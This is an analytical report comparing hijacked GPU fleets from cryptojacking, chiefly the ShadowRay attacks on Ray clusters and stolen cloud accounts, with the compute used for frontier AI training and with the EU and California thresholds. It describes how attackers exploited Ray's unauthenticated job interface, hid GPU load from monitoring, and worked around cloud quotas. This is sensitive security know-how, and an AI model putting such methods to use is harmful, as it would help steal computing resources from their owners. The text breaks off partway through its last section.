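# The largest hijacked GPU fleets compared with the computing needs of frontier AI training

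## How are hijacked GPUs counted and converted into training compute?

Cryptojacking is the use of other people's computers, without their permission, to mine cryptocurrency. A mining program repeats one calculation with slightly different inputs until a result meets a target, and the currency's network awards new coins to whoever finds such a result. Mining uses a lot of electricity and hardware. On rented machines it generally costs more than it earns, so it is most profitable when someone else pays the bill. Criminals have run mining software on hijacked office computers, web servers and cloud accounts for years, and some of these machines contained GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI models.

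Those cases raise the question of how far a criminal group would get, compared with the companies that train the most capable models, if it used its stolen chips for training instead of mining. Answering it requires a count of the chips, the number of hours the group held them, and a conversion into the unit that researchers and lawmakers use to measure training. The conversion is simple arithmetic, and most of the uncertainty comes from the counts.

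### Chips, operations and hours

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many calculations in parallel, which makes it useful for training AI models and mining some cryptocurrencies. Two of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, the A100 and the newer H100, are convenient yardsticks because so much published training has run on them. A server commonly holds four or eight GPUs and is called a node. A cluster is a group of nodes that its operator manages as one system.

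One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. FLOP per second, which chip makers write as "FLOPS", measures the speed of a chip or a fleet. The amount of work a fleet does depends on both its speed and how long it runs, so ten GPUs held for two months do more than a thousand held for an afternoon. The GPU-hour, one GPU running for one hour, accounts for both the number of GPUs and the time they run.

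NVIDIA lists the A100's peak as 312 trillion operations per second in BFLOAT16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training. For the H100, its product page lists 1,979 trillion, but that figure applies only with "sparsity", a feature that lets the chip skip half of the numbers in a calculation when they are zero. Ordinary training doesn't use this feature, so the relevant peak is half the listed figure, about 989 trillion. Lockwood, in *peak FLOPS*, gets the same number by multiplying the chip's 528 matrix units by 1,024 operations per clock cycle and 1.83 billion cycles per second. Using the listed figure would therefore double the estimate of an H100 fleet's computing power for ordinary training. The H100 also comes as a plug-in card with a lower peak, which works out at about 756 trillion from the NVIDIA datasheet.

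Chips always train below their peak speed because they have to wait for data from memory and from other chips, and because some steps cannot start until others have finished. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into useful training work, and for large language models it is usually between 20% and 60%. At 40%, the middle of that range, an A100 delivers about 1.25 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second and an H100 about 4 × 10^14, so one H100 does the work of 3.2 A100s. A mixed fleet can therefore be counted in H100-equivalents. For a hijacked fleet, though, 40% is a generous assumption, because the figure comes from training runs on purpose-built clusters with fast internal networks, which their operators spent months tuning.

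### The conversion

With those quantities in hand, the formula is:

FLOP = number of GPUs × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula, with different symbols, in its guidelines for companies that must work out whether the EU's AI law applies to them. If a group holds 1,000 A100s for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), the formula gives 1,000 × (312 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (2.6 × 10^6), or roughly 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

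The same calculation can give the fleet size needed to reach a compute target, such as the 10^25 FLOP that serves as a legal threshold in Europe. An H100 yields 1.44 × 10^18 useful FLOP per hour, so the target takes about 6.9 million H100-hours, or about 3,200 H100s running continuously for ninety days (2,160 hours). An A100 yields 4.5 × 10^17 useful FLOP per hour, so the target takes about 22 million A100-hours, or about 10,300 A100s over the same ninety days. The total compute from the hypothetical group's 1,000 A100s is about a thirtieth of the target.

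| Training compute | H100-hours | A100-hours | H100s for 90 days | A100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | 22 million | 3,200 | 10,300 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | 220 million | 32,000 | 103,000 |

Ninety days is a realistic assumption for the length of a training run, since leading developers' runs mostly last two to four months. A longer run would need fewer chips. A group that somehow kept its machines for a full year would need only about 800 H100s to reach 10^25.

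The table's entries assume 40% utilisation. They would double at 20% and shrink by a third at 60%. The European Commission tells developers to count all operations equally whatever their precision, and an H100 works twice as fast in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, so a group that managed to train in 8 bits could in principle halve its H100-hours. The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode. The Commission's worked examples use 50% utilisation. In one of them, it converts the 370,000 H100-hours used to train a small language model to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 40% utilisation the result would be 5.3 × 10^23, about a fifth lower, which is within the 30% margin of error that the Commission accepts from developers. Even an error of a factor of two is small compared with the uncertainty about how many GPUs a criminal group held, where estimates can differ a hundredfold.

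Training compute can also be estimated without hardware data. For most language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). The factor of six is the sum of two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to adjust the model afterwards. The European Commission applies this formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens and gets 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is about 52,000 H100-hours. Outsiders who estimate the compute behind commercial models, such as the research group Epoch AI, use whichever method the developer's disclosures allow. Only the hardware method works for hijacked machines, because there is no model to measure.

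### The two legal thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places duties on a model's developer. Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act (AI Act Service Desk, text as it stood on 27 July 2026), a general-purpose AI model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Such a model is classed as one "with systemic risk", and its provider takes on extra obligations. The European Commission can also place a model in this class by decision, based on its capabilities, and must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

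California's threshold is ten times higher. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. According to the law firm summary in Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the bill defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (a broadly trained model that people can adapt to many tasks) trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Anyone who has trained one, or has begun to, is a "frontier developer", although most of the bill's obligations apply only to large developers.

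Both numbers are useful fixed reference points for judging a hijacked fleet, whether or not a thief would report the training. The largest of today's frontier training runs (those that produce the most capable models of their time) have exceeded both.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's total training compute includes the training itself, later fine-tuning, and the generation of any private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards. The total excludes failed experiments, exploratory research and safety testing, so a developer that reports 10^25 FLOP for a model has used more than that to produce it. A criminal group with exactly 10^25 FLOP would have to succeed on its first attempt, because it would have no compute left for trial runs.

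### From exposed to controlled

The number of GPUs to use in this calculation is harder to establish than the arithmetic. A machine is exposed if anyone on the internet can reach it, compromised if there is evidence that someone broke in, and controlled if there is evidence that it ran the attacker's work. Attackers gain computing power only from machines they control. The owner of a GPU that is merely exposed still has full use of it, and an intruder who copies some passwords and leaves gains no GPU-hours.

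Servers that are only exposed to attack can end up being counted as compromised, as happened with a cryptojacking campaign against Ray, an open-source framework for spreading AI work over many machines. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), a post from the security company Oligo Security, reported that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet. Further down, the post gives the number as "over 200,000", "with a portion confirmed as vulnerable or already compromised", but doesn't say how large that portion was. It also notes that some of the servers were honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to watch attackers. Later accounts of the campaign reported 230,000 compromised servers.

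The count of 230,000 covers servers that answered a scan. Nobody has shown that most of them had a GPU, let alone that one group was using them, so the evidence doesn't support treating them as a single hijacked GPU fleet. If attackers did control them all and each held one A100, the fleet would deliver about 2.9 × 10^19 useful FLOP per second and pass the European threshold in four days. With eight A100s per server, it would take half a day.

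The post is also imprecise about the earlier ShadowRay campaign. Lumelsky and Elbaz write in one place that only thousands of exposed Ray servers were visible at the time, and in another that thousands of exposed servers had already been compromised. Taken literally, this would mean that attackers had got into a large share of the Ray servers on the open internet. That is possible, but it seems more likely that Lumelsky and Elbaz mixed up "exposed" and "compromised". A caption in the post also calls the growth to more than 200,000 a tenfold increase, which implies a starting point of roughly 20,000 rather than a few thousand.

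### What each kind of evidence can show

A GPU total can be observed, inferred from the money involved, or based on assumptions where evidence is missing, and many published totals combine all three. When the gaps in the evidence are wide, it is often most honest to report a ceiling, which is the largest total the evidence allows if every unknown is resolved in the attacker's favour. How close the ceiling is to the true total depends on where the evidence came from.

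The 230,000 figure comes from internet scans. A scanning service (Lumelsky and Elbaz credit Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices) sends requests to a vast number of addresses and records which ones reply. This measures exposure well enough, but not the number of machines behind each reply, since one address can lead to a cluster with hundreds of nodes or to a student's laptop. A scan also misses machines that attackers reached some other way, such as with a stolen password. The scan count is a reasonable limit on the number of Ray servers that outsiders could attack directly, but it provides very little information about the number of GPUs.

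Cluster dashboards are far better evidence when researchers can access them. A dashboard is the web page on which an operator sees a cluster's nodes, processors, GPUs and jobs. If it lists the hardware and shows the attacker's jobs in the job history, that is close to directly observing that the attacker controlled the cluster. Lumelsky and Elbaz used dashboards to establish that some of the hijacked clusters contained A100s. However, researchers examine only a handful of clusters and tend to write about the most striking ones, so multiplying the size of one of these by the number of exposed servers does not give a meaningful total.

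Dashboard readings can also mislead. In one compromised cluster, Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use while nearly 24 gigabytes of GPU memory were occupied. Lumelsky and Elbaz concluded that a miner was running out of the dashboard's view. A count based on the percentage would have included no GPUs from that cluster. Elsewhere, the attackers' software claimed about 60% of a cluster's processors and left the rest to the owner, so counting every chip in a cluster they controlled gives an upper limit on what they used.

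Investigators can also use data from mining pools. Most miners join a pool, which shares out the rewards, and many pools publish each account's mining speed, sometimes as a ranking. This figure is useful because it combines the output of all the victims' machines, including those that no researcher found. But the speed is given in guesses per second, and converting it to a number of GPUs requires knowing which coin and which chips were involved. The miners in ShadowRay 2.0 reported to a pool for Monero, whose developers designed its mining to favour ordinary processors, so a fleet with hardly any GPUs can rank high. An account also doesn't always correspond to one campaign, and Lumelsky and Elbaz saw this group switch to a new pool and a new wallet along the way.

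Itemised cloud bills are excellent evidence of GPU-hours, because the provider records each machine's type and how long it ran. The public normally sees only the total in dollars and has to estimate the GPU-hours from that.

Police can seize servers, wallets and chat logs that outside researchers won't see, and they have to prove who controlled what. But their announcements usually count victims, accounts, devices or money. Most of the hijacked devices in a police total may have no GPU useful for training.

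Calculating GPU-hours requires knowing how long attackers held each machine, but these sources mostly report the length of the campaign. Lumelsky and Elbaz found signs that ShadowRay 2.0 could have been active since September 2024, about fourteen months before they published. One of the attackers' connections that they watched had been open for 22 hours. If attackers held a GPU for 22 hours and an estimate counts it for fourteen months, the estimate is too high by a factor of more than 450. Attackers lose machines when owners notice them, when clusters shut down at the end of a project, and when rival gangs push them out. Multiplying the largest fleet ever seen by the whole length of the campaign therefore gives only an upper bound.

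Most of the totals come from security companies, and they need careful reading even if the companies are honest. These companies sell protection, so a large number helps them; the ShadowRay 2.0 post mentions that Oligo's product had already protected its customers. They rarely publish the list of machines behind a count, so nobody else can check it for honeypots or duplicates. Lumelsky and Elbaz watched several criminal groups fight over the same clusters, and if two companies each report on a different group, the same GPU can appear in both totals. But only these companies have looked inside many of the machines, so their findings about a particular cluster deserve a good deal of trust, more than their headline totals do.

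### From a bill to a number of GPUs

When the number of hijacked GPUs is unknown but the bill is known, the bill limits how many GPUs could have been running. Dividing the bill by the hourly price of one GPU gives GPU-hours, and dividing GPU-hours by the hours in the period gives the average number of GPUs running.

The number of GPU-hours a bill represents depends on the hourly price, which varies widely. CodeSOTA's *H100 SXM* (2026), a hardware price guide dated April 2026, lists an H100-hour at $1.65 on the rental marketplace Vast.ai and at $6.88 on Amazon's cloud service AWS. If a stolen account ran up $1 million in 30 days, the bill would cover about 145,000 H100-hours at the AWS price, equivalent to some 200 H100s running throughout. At the Vast.ai price, it would cover about 606,000 hours, or 840 H100s. That is 2.1 × 10^23 to 8.7 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute. For the A100, Lumelsky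 and Elbaz quote $3 to $4 an hour on cloud platforms, so the same bill would cover at most 333,000 A100-hours, or 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The result is an upper bound because it is calculated as if every dollar was spent on GPUs of the chosen kind, running the whole time. A real bill also includes CPUs, storage and data transfer. Some of the GPUs will have been older models that do less work per dollar, and some will have sat idle between jobs.

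Dividing the bill by a price per GPU-hour gives a ceiling on GPU-hours only if the price is the lowest plausible one. A typical price gives a middling estimate that the true figure could exceed. The lowest plausible price depends on the case. For an AWS bill, the Vast.ai price is far too low and makes the ceiling needlessly high, and a bill from 2021 cannot include H100s, which came out in 2022. Discounts, free credits that never reached the bill, and charges that the provider cancelled before anyone added them up can all push the true figure above the calculated ceiling. The method does not work for hardware that the victim owned, because the theft produced no invoice beyond a higher electricity bill.

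A reported loss can be checked quickly by multiplying the H100-hours a training run needs by the hourly price. The 6.9 million H100-hours needed for 10^25 FLOP cost about $11.5 million at $1.65 an hour and about $48 million at the AWS price. For 10^26 FLOP, the amounts are $115 million and $480 million. At those prices, a cloud bill well below $11.5 million did not pay for enough H100 time to reach even the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

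The test applies to what the victim was charged, but reports often give the criminals' earnings instead, which need a different conversion. Mining usually earns less than the machines cost to rent, so dividing the proceeds by a rental price gives too few GPU-hours, and the result is not a ceiling. The right divisor is what one GPU could earn per hour from that coin at that time. Coin prices can double or halve within months, so the estimate's accuracy depends on knowing when the mining took place.

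## How much computing power did the ShadowRay campaigns control?

ShadowRay is Oligo Security's name for a weakness in Ray and for the first wave of attacks that exploited it, between September 2023 and March 2024. Oligo reported a second wave, by different attackers, in November 2025. In both, criminals hijacked clusters that companies had built for AI work, so the two campaigns are strong candidates for the largest hijacked GPU fleet on record. Oligo valued the machines in the first campaign at "almost a billion USD" and a single cluster in the second at up to $4 million a year. It didn't publish a GPU count for either, so any estimate has to start from those dollar values and a few direct observations.

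### How one open dashboard gave away a whole cluster

Ray runs a Python program on many machines at once, which the largest AI models require because they don't fit in one machine's memory. It splits the work into tasks, sends each task to a machine with a free processor or GPU, and collects the results. Uber, Amazon and OpenAI all use it, according to *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, Oligo Security's March 2024 post on the first ShadowRay campaign.

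Users submit work to Ray as "jobs" through an interface on the cluster's dashboard. A job can be almost any command. In the versions the attackers exploited, the interface didn't check who was submitting the job, so anyone who could reach it over the network could run a program on the cluster, including a cryptocurrency miner.

Ray is designed to start programs on many nodes, so an attacker who could submit jobs could use the entire cluster at once, including its GPUs. An intruder who breaks into an ordinary server gets only one machine and must do more work to reach the next. Lumelsky and Elbaz saw attackers in the second campaign use Ray's scheduler to start their software on every active node.

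Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, has never accepted that the missing login is a flaw. *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) gives its reasons in a reply to reports of five CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Anyscale treated four as bugs and fixed them, but said the missing login was neither a vulnerability nor a bug, because Ray is meant to run whatever code its users send. In its view, users must protect the cluster through the network around it, by blocking access from untrusted machines, including everything on the public internet. Anyscale had not added a login because it feared that users would trust it too much and neglect their networks, but it promised one for a later version. The entry *CVE-2023-48022* in OSV, an open-source vulnerability database, still lists the flaw as disputed and notes that users can turn on authentication from version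 2.52.0.

The warning was clear, but Oligo Security found that Ray's official set-up guide for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, encouraged a setting that opened the dashboard to every network the machine was connected to. Many automated scanners also ignore disputed vulnerabilities, so a company could scan its systems and find nothing wrong. Both problems help explain how some machines stayed under attackers' control for months.

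### What Oligo saw in the first campaign

Oligo Security found hundreds of compromised clusters over a few weeks. Most already had mining software or a "reverse shell", a connection that lets an attacker control a machine remotely. The researchers could read the attackers' commands in the clusters' job histories, which is good evidence that the attackers controlled them. The attacks followed similar enough patterns that the researchers suspected a single group.

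There is much less evidence about the hardware. The post says that most nodes had GPUs, but it lists the hardware of only one compromised machine, which contained A6000s. The A6000 is a workstation card with about half the A100's speed in 16-bit training. Oligo doesn't give the total number of GPUs or break them down by model.

The number of machines is also uncertain. The post's title refers to thousands of servers and its text to hundreds of clusters, which would be consistent if the average cluster had about ten nodes. *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (Censys, 2024) reported only 315 hosts with exposed Ray dashboards on 28 March 2024, based on the security company's independent scan of the internet. A cluster normally has one dashboard, so 315 hosts could well be 315 clusters, close to Oligo's "hundreds". Some owners may already have closed their dashboards,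 since Oligo had been warning companies privately. Afghanistan, an unlikely place for AI clusters, came second in Censys' list of affected countries, which may mean that some of the hosts were decoys or that the scan mislocated them.

Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*, an entry in the security company's vulnerability database, gives a much larger figure of "hundreds to thousands of servers" per compromised cluster, which it credits to the news site Help Net Security. Even 200 clusters of 200 servers would make 40,000 servers, which is hard to reconcile with Oligo's "thousands". Oligo wrote only that each cluster had "many nodes". Wiz's range may describe the biggest clusters, but it is a poor basis for estimating the average cluster's size.

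Oligo's claim of seven months of attacks is based on the earliest reverse shell it traced, which dates from 5 September 2023. But the first miner it noticed dates from 21 February 2024, about five weeks before its post came out. MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of attack campaigns, repeats the seven-month span and says the attackers used GPUs for mining. Its only reference is Oligo's post, so it isn't independent evidence.

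### Testing "almost a billion USD"

Oligo Security didn't show how it arrived at almost a billion dollars. Just before that figure, the post says that a GPU machine on AWS can cost as much as $858,480 a year, which is $98 an hour. Dividing one by the other gives the size of the fleet:

$1 billion ÷ $858,480 per machine-year ≈ 1,165 machines

Oligo doesn't name the machine, but the price fits one with eight H100s, AWS's most powerful type at the time. With eight GPUs per machine, the fleet would have had about 9,300 GPUs. Running for all seven months, or about 5,100 hours, it would have delivered about 48 million GPU-hours.

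The 9,300 is best read as a number of H100-equivalents. Dividing a billion dollars by the highest price gives the fewest machines, and the same sum would cover more if the clusters contained cheaper GPUs. At $3 to $4 an hour, the A100 price that Lumelsky and Elbaz quote, it would cover 28,500 to 38,000 A100s for a year. But an A100 does less than a third of an H100's work, so those A100s would be equivalent to between 8,900 and 11,900 H100s. Assuming a lower price therefore greatly increases the number of chips but hardly changes the amount of training they could do.

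Oligo may instead have counted machines and multiplied by its highest price. That would mean about 1,165 machines in total, and any with fewer than eight GPUs, or with GPUs weaker than H100s, would bring the fleet below 9,300 H100-equivalents. The one published hardware listing includes A6000s, which suggests that many machines had weaker GPUs. Eight A6000s train models about as fast as 1.25 H100s.

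It is also unclear whether the billion dollars is a year's rent, though the annual price given just before it suggests that it is. If Oligo meant seven months' rent, the total would be 82 million GPU-hours instead of 48 million.

Either way, the true total was probably far lower. Oligo's billion dollars is the value of machines that "might have been compromised", so it may include clusters that nobody had broken into. On-demand list prices are also the highest rental prices, so they inflate the dollar value of a fleet. Part of that value comes from processors, memory and nodes without GPUs.

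The post doesn't show that the attackers held all the machines at the same time. Oligo based its valuation on clusters it had seen "in the last few weeks alone", and the attackers could have lost some of them before taking over others. Multiplying the whole fleet by seven months also assumes that it was at full size in September 2023, but the only known trace of the attackers on a Ray cluster from that month is a single reverse shell. If the mining began in late February, 9,300 GPUs would have delivered fewer than 8 million GPU-hours by publication.

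The attackers' mining rank fits a fleet of hundreds or a few thousand modest machines better than one worth a billion dollars a year. One of their accounts ranked 148th out of 3,216 in a pool for Zephyr, a small cryptocurrency derived from Monero. Oligo points out that this put them in the top 5%, but a group with a billion-dollar fleet should have ranked much closer to first. Miners produce Zephyr mostly with ordinary processors, and 1,165 of AWS's eight-H100 machines would have come with more than 200,000 virtual processors. The ranking covers only part of the attackers' output, however, because they also used other pools and at least one program made for GPU mining.

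### The second campaign

A new group, which called itself IronErn440, ran ShadowRay 2.0, so its fleet shouldn't be added to the earlier one as if a single group had held both. Lumelsky and Elbaz watched the group closely for about two weeks in November 2025 and saw signs that it might have been active since September 2024. They didn't publish how many clusters it controlled, and the count of 230,000 exposed servers can't be used as that total.

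Lumelsky and Elbaz write that the group specifically targeted clusters with NVIDIA GPUs, especially A100s, and they show one such cluster without saying how many GPUs it had. The evidence that the attackers were using those chips is indirect and comes from the cluster whose dashboard showed 0% GPU use while nearly 24 gigabytes of GPU memory were occupied. An A100 has 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single chip could account for all of it. An AI model that the owner had loaded but wasn't using would produce the same pattern. Lumelsky and Elbaz had access to the running processes, so they may well be right that a hidden miner was responsible, but this is one reading from one cluster. Another compromised cluster had 1,000 gigabytes of ordinary memory, about as much as one large server with eight A100s.

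The most impressive discovery was a cluster with more than a thousand active nodes. The post values it at over $3 million a year in one place and, in another, values clusters "with thousands of machines" at $4 million a year. It isn't clear whether these are two estimates for the same cluster. The higher one gives the more generous result. If every dollar went on A100s at $3 to $4 an hour, then:

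$4 million ÷ $4 per GPU-hour = 1.0 million A100-hours a year

$4 million ÷ $3 per GPU-hour ≈ 1.3 million A100-hours a year

That is equivalent to 115 to 150 A100s running continuously for a year. A university department could have a good-sized cluster with that many GPUs, but it is far fewer than the roughly one thousand machines in the description.

There were probably far fewer GPUs. Four million dollars a year for a thousand nodes is 46 cents per node per hour, and the $3 million valuation gives 34 cents. A node with even one A100 would cost at least six times as much. AWS charges about 40 cents an hour for a machine with eight virtual processors and no GPU. If most of the nodes were like that, the rest of the $4 million would pay for about 20 A100s.

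The attackers' behaviour also fits a cluster of ordinary processors. The screenshot that Lumelsky and Elbaz describe shows processors at full load on 60% of the cluster, but does not show GPU use. The group's software checked for at least four processors, a minimum the attackers later raised to eight. If we generously assume that the cluster's entire value was in A100 GPUs, 60% of it would have given the attackers the equivalent of 70 to 90 A100s.

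The attackers seem to have become more interested in GPUs during the campaign. After GitLab, the code-hosting site they were using, removed their account on 5 November 2025, they moved to GitHub and added a miner that made better use of GPUs. They also ranked first in a new mining pool, compared with 148th in the earlier one, but the new pool had only a little over a hundred registered miners. A single cluster of a thousand busy nodes could plausibly have topped it. Lumelsky and Elbaz don't name the pool, but their list of technical traces includes one for Zano, a coin that people mine with GPUs. If the pool was for Zano, ranking first is evidence of some real GPU power, although nobody can convert that into a number of chips without knowing the mining speed.

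How long the group held its machines is also uncertain, because rival gangs kept shutting down each other's miners. But the group recovered quickly from interference. When GitHub blocked its account on 17 November, the group opened another within two hours.

### Attacks on Ray in 2026

Attackers kept using open Ray dashboards after the second campaign became public. *TeamPCP, An Emerging Force in the Cloud Native and Ransomware Landscape* (Morag, 2026) describes a group whose automated attacks began in December 2025. The group broke into several kinds of exposed system, including Ray, and made money in several ways, including mining, extortion and data theft. *Cloud‑Native Cybercrime Group TeamPCP Targets Docker, Kubernetes, and Redis*, from Black & White Path, reports that the group compromised at least 60,000 servers, over 60% of them on Microsoft's cloud. It doesn't give a GPU count or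 the share of servers compromised through Ray. Most of the other systems the group targeted, such as databases and web applications, don't need GPUs, so the 60,000 servers can't be treated as a GPU fleet.

TeamPCP then lost some of its machines to a competitor. SentinelOne's *PCPJack* describes a program that spreads through the same kinds of exposed system, including Ray, and deliberately deletes TeamPCP's software, miners included, wherever it finds it. The program steals passwords and doesn't mine. Infosecurity Magazine's *PCPJack Campaign Boots TeamPCP Off Compromised Machines* quotes the SentinelOne researcher Delamotte as saying that nearly all moderately sophisticated attacks on cloud systems install a miner at some point. Because PCPJack doesn't, it adds nothing to the known total of stolen GPU-hours, and it probably cut some of TeamPCP's mining short.

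*SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) summarises a mining operation that researchers at Elastic Security Labs observed in late October 2026. The attackers, using a toolkit called SANSAR, got in through an exposed Ray job interface, listed the machine's GPUs, and installed one miner for CPUs and another for GPUs. The toolkit also falsified the GPU readings so that monitoring software showed no load. This makes Lumelsky and Elbaz's explanation of their own 0% reading somewhat more believable, since at least one group of miners has faked such readings. The article describes how one attack worked and gives no number of victims or GPUs.

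The other development was a separate flaw in Ray, CVE-2025-62593. On 17 August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and gave federal agencies three days to fix it. An attack starts when a developer who is running Ray visits a malicious web page. It comes through the developer's browser, so the cluster doesn't have to be reachable from the internet. A company could therefore follow Anyscale's advice to keep strangers off its network and still be vulnerable. Anyscale did treat this one as a flaw and fixed it in version 2.52.0.

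The flaw probably didn't give anyone many GPUs. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) says that it affects developers running development and testing environments, where a machine may have one GPU or none, although attackers can also use it to reach Ray clusters nearby on the same network. Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* (2026) includes research infrastructure and AI platforms among the places at risk. It also reports that the operators of RondoDox adopted the flaw within days of its disclosure. RondoDox is a network of hijacked devices that floods websites with traffic, which takes internet connections rather than GPUs. Godinho's *RondoDox Botnet* counts 174 vulnerabilities that its operators have exploited. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* notes that CISA publishes no details of how attackers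 are using the flaws on its list. None of these accounts gives a number of victims or GPUs.

### Estimates in GPU-hours

This evidence is not enough to estimate GPU-hours for the 2026 attacks. A range can be estimated for the two ShadowRay campaigns, provided the guesses in it are clearly marked.

The low estimate for the first campaign is about 130,000 GPU-hours. The cluster count is based on observation, with "hundreds" taken to mean 200. The other inputs are assumptions that each cluster had two A6000s, which allows for test installations and decoys, and that the attackers kept them for two weeks.

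The central estimate is 2,400 GPUs and 2 million GPU-hours. It assumes 300 clusters with eight A6000s each, used for five weeks. The number of clusters is close to the number of dashboards that Censys found, and five weeks is the time between the first known miner and Oligo's post. Eight GPUs per cluster would fit ten nodes, most with one GPU, as Oligo's description suggests. The number of GPUs per node is the weakest assumption. If it was four instead of one, the total would be 8 million GPU-hours. Even if all 2,400 GPUs had been A100s, they would have rented for $63 million to $84 million a year, less than a tenth of Oligo's valuation.

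The ceiling of 48 million GPU-hours is inferred from the billion-dollar figure, assuming that this was a year's rent for H100 machines and that the attackers held all of them for the full seven months.

The low estimate for the second campaign is about 5,400 GPU-hours. It assumes two clusters of eight A100s each, held for the two weeks in which Lumelsky and Elbaz were watching. They observed attacks on A100 clusters, but the number of clusters and the number of chips in each are assumptions.

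A higher estimate depends on how many other clusters the group had and how big they were. Lumelsky and Elbaz presumably wrote about the largest one they found. If the second-largest was half its size, the third-largest a third, and so on, a thousand clusters would add up to about 7.5 times the largest one, and 230,000 to about 13 times. The sizes of cities and companies roughly fit this pattern. The total grows slowly because most of the clusters would be tiny.

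The central estimate assumes a thousand clusters worth a total of $30 million a year, based on the $4 million valuation of the largest. If A100s at $3.50 an hour made up a fifth of that value, the group controlled nearly 200 of them. Three months of use would come to about 430,000 GPU-hours. Only the $4 million valuation and the hourly price come from Lumelsky and Elbaz. The other inputs are assumptions, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

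The ceiling assumes that each of the 230,000 exposed servers was a cluster the group controlled, that all the money went on A100s at $3 an hour, and that the group held everything for fourteen months. That gives almost 2,000 A100s and 20 million GPU-hours. This ceiling is less certain than the one for the first campaign because it depends on the assumed pattern of cluster sizes. A second cluster as large as the first, somewhere that Lumelsky and Elbaz didn't look, would raise it.

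| Campaign | Estimate | Fleet and time held | GPU-hours | Equivalent H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (2023–2024) | Low | 400 A6000s, 2 weeks | 130,000 | 21,000 |
| First (2023–2024) | Central | 2,400 A6000s, 5 weeks | 2 million | 310,000 |
| First (2023–2024) | Ceiling | 9,300 H100s, 7 months | 48 million | 48 million |
| Second (2024–2025) | Low | 16 A100s, 2 weeks | 5,400 | 1,700 |
| Second (2024–2025) | Central | 200 A100s, 3 months | 430,000 | 130,000 |
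| Second (2024–2025) | Ceiling | 2,000 A100s, 14 months | 20 million | 6.3 million |

In H100-hours, the ceiling for the first campaign is about 150 times the central estimate. Roughly a factor of six comes from assuming H100s instead of A6000s, another factor of six from assuming a longer time, and a factor of four from assuming more GPUs. A list of the GPUs in even thirty of the compromised clusters, chosen at random, would narrow the range considerably. Oligo's researchers could see such lists on the dashboards, but they haven't published one.

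These figures cover only the clusters themselves. In both campaigns, the researchers also found cloud credentials on the compromised machines, which an attacker could have used to rent more GPUs at the victim's expense.

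## How much computing power have hijacked cloud accounts yielded?

The ShadowRay attackers took over machines that their victims were already running, so they could never have more GPUs than the victims' clusters contained. Someone who steals the password or access key to a cloud account can start new machines, and the provider bills the account's owner. A small company's account could therefore yield more GPUs than the company has ever used. In one Ukrainian case, police say that a single hacker created more than a million virtual servers. (A virtual server, or virtual machine, is a share of a physical computer that the provider rents out as if it were a whole one.)

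### Quotas, bills and alarms

Cloud providers set quotas on how many machines of each type a customer can run at once in each region. A thief who hijacks an account gets its quotas too. In a 2023 report on cryptojacking, Microsoft described thieves who couldn't raise these limits and instead used up the available quota in one region after another. Thieves with enough control over an account can request an increase, but Microsoft reviews the requests, so asking may expose the theft. Some thieves did get increases, up to a month before they started the machines.

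Quotas can be strictest for GPUs. The default quota for GPU machines in Microsoft's machine-learning service is zero, according to *Cloud shadows*, a post on a Microsoft security blog (Pranavahebbar, 2025). A thief who takes over a student's account may therefore be unable to start any GPUs there without Microsoft's approval, while a company that trains models may already have permission for hundreds.

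The number of stolen accounts is a poor guide to computing power. In the 2025 campaign that Pranavahebbar describes, one attacker's machine compromised over 51,000 accounts within days, but the attacker started only 154 virtual machines. Most of the accounts presumably lacked permission to rent anything. The attacker used 86 of the virtual machines to guess more passwords, and also sent 2.6 million spam emails. At one point the attacker requested a quota of 960 processor cores, on a machine type without GPUs. One group of machines lasted less than three hours and another a full day.

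A cloud machine with eight A100s typically has 96 virtual processors. If a request for a GPU quota of 960 virtual processors succeeded, it would cover ten machines, or 80 A100s, which would deliver 1,920 A100-hours in a full day.

A thief has to make money before the owner or the provider notices. Microsoft saw one thief set up all of its machines within three hours. *Google Cloud outlines targeted response to cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) lists illicit mining among the abuses that Google's cloud division detects and contains. If nobody reacts to an alarm, the owner may find out from the bill. Microsoft reported bills of more than $300,000, but did not make clear whether one victim owed that much or several did together. At the earlier price of $3 to $4 per A100-hour, $300,000 would cover 75,000 to 100,000 A100-hours.

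### The million servers

On 9 January 2024, police arrested a 29-year-old man in Mykolaiv, southern Ukraine. Europol, the EU's police agency, said he had probably mined over $2 million in cryptocurrency (announcement reposted by IEU Monitoring, 2024). OCCRP's *Ukrainian Police Arrest Cryptojacking Hacker* (2024) puts the total at nearly $2 million over two years, but the difference is too small to affect the estimates.

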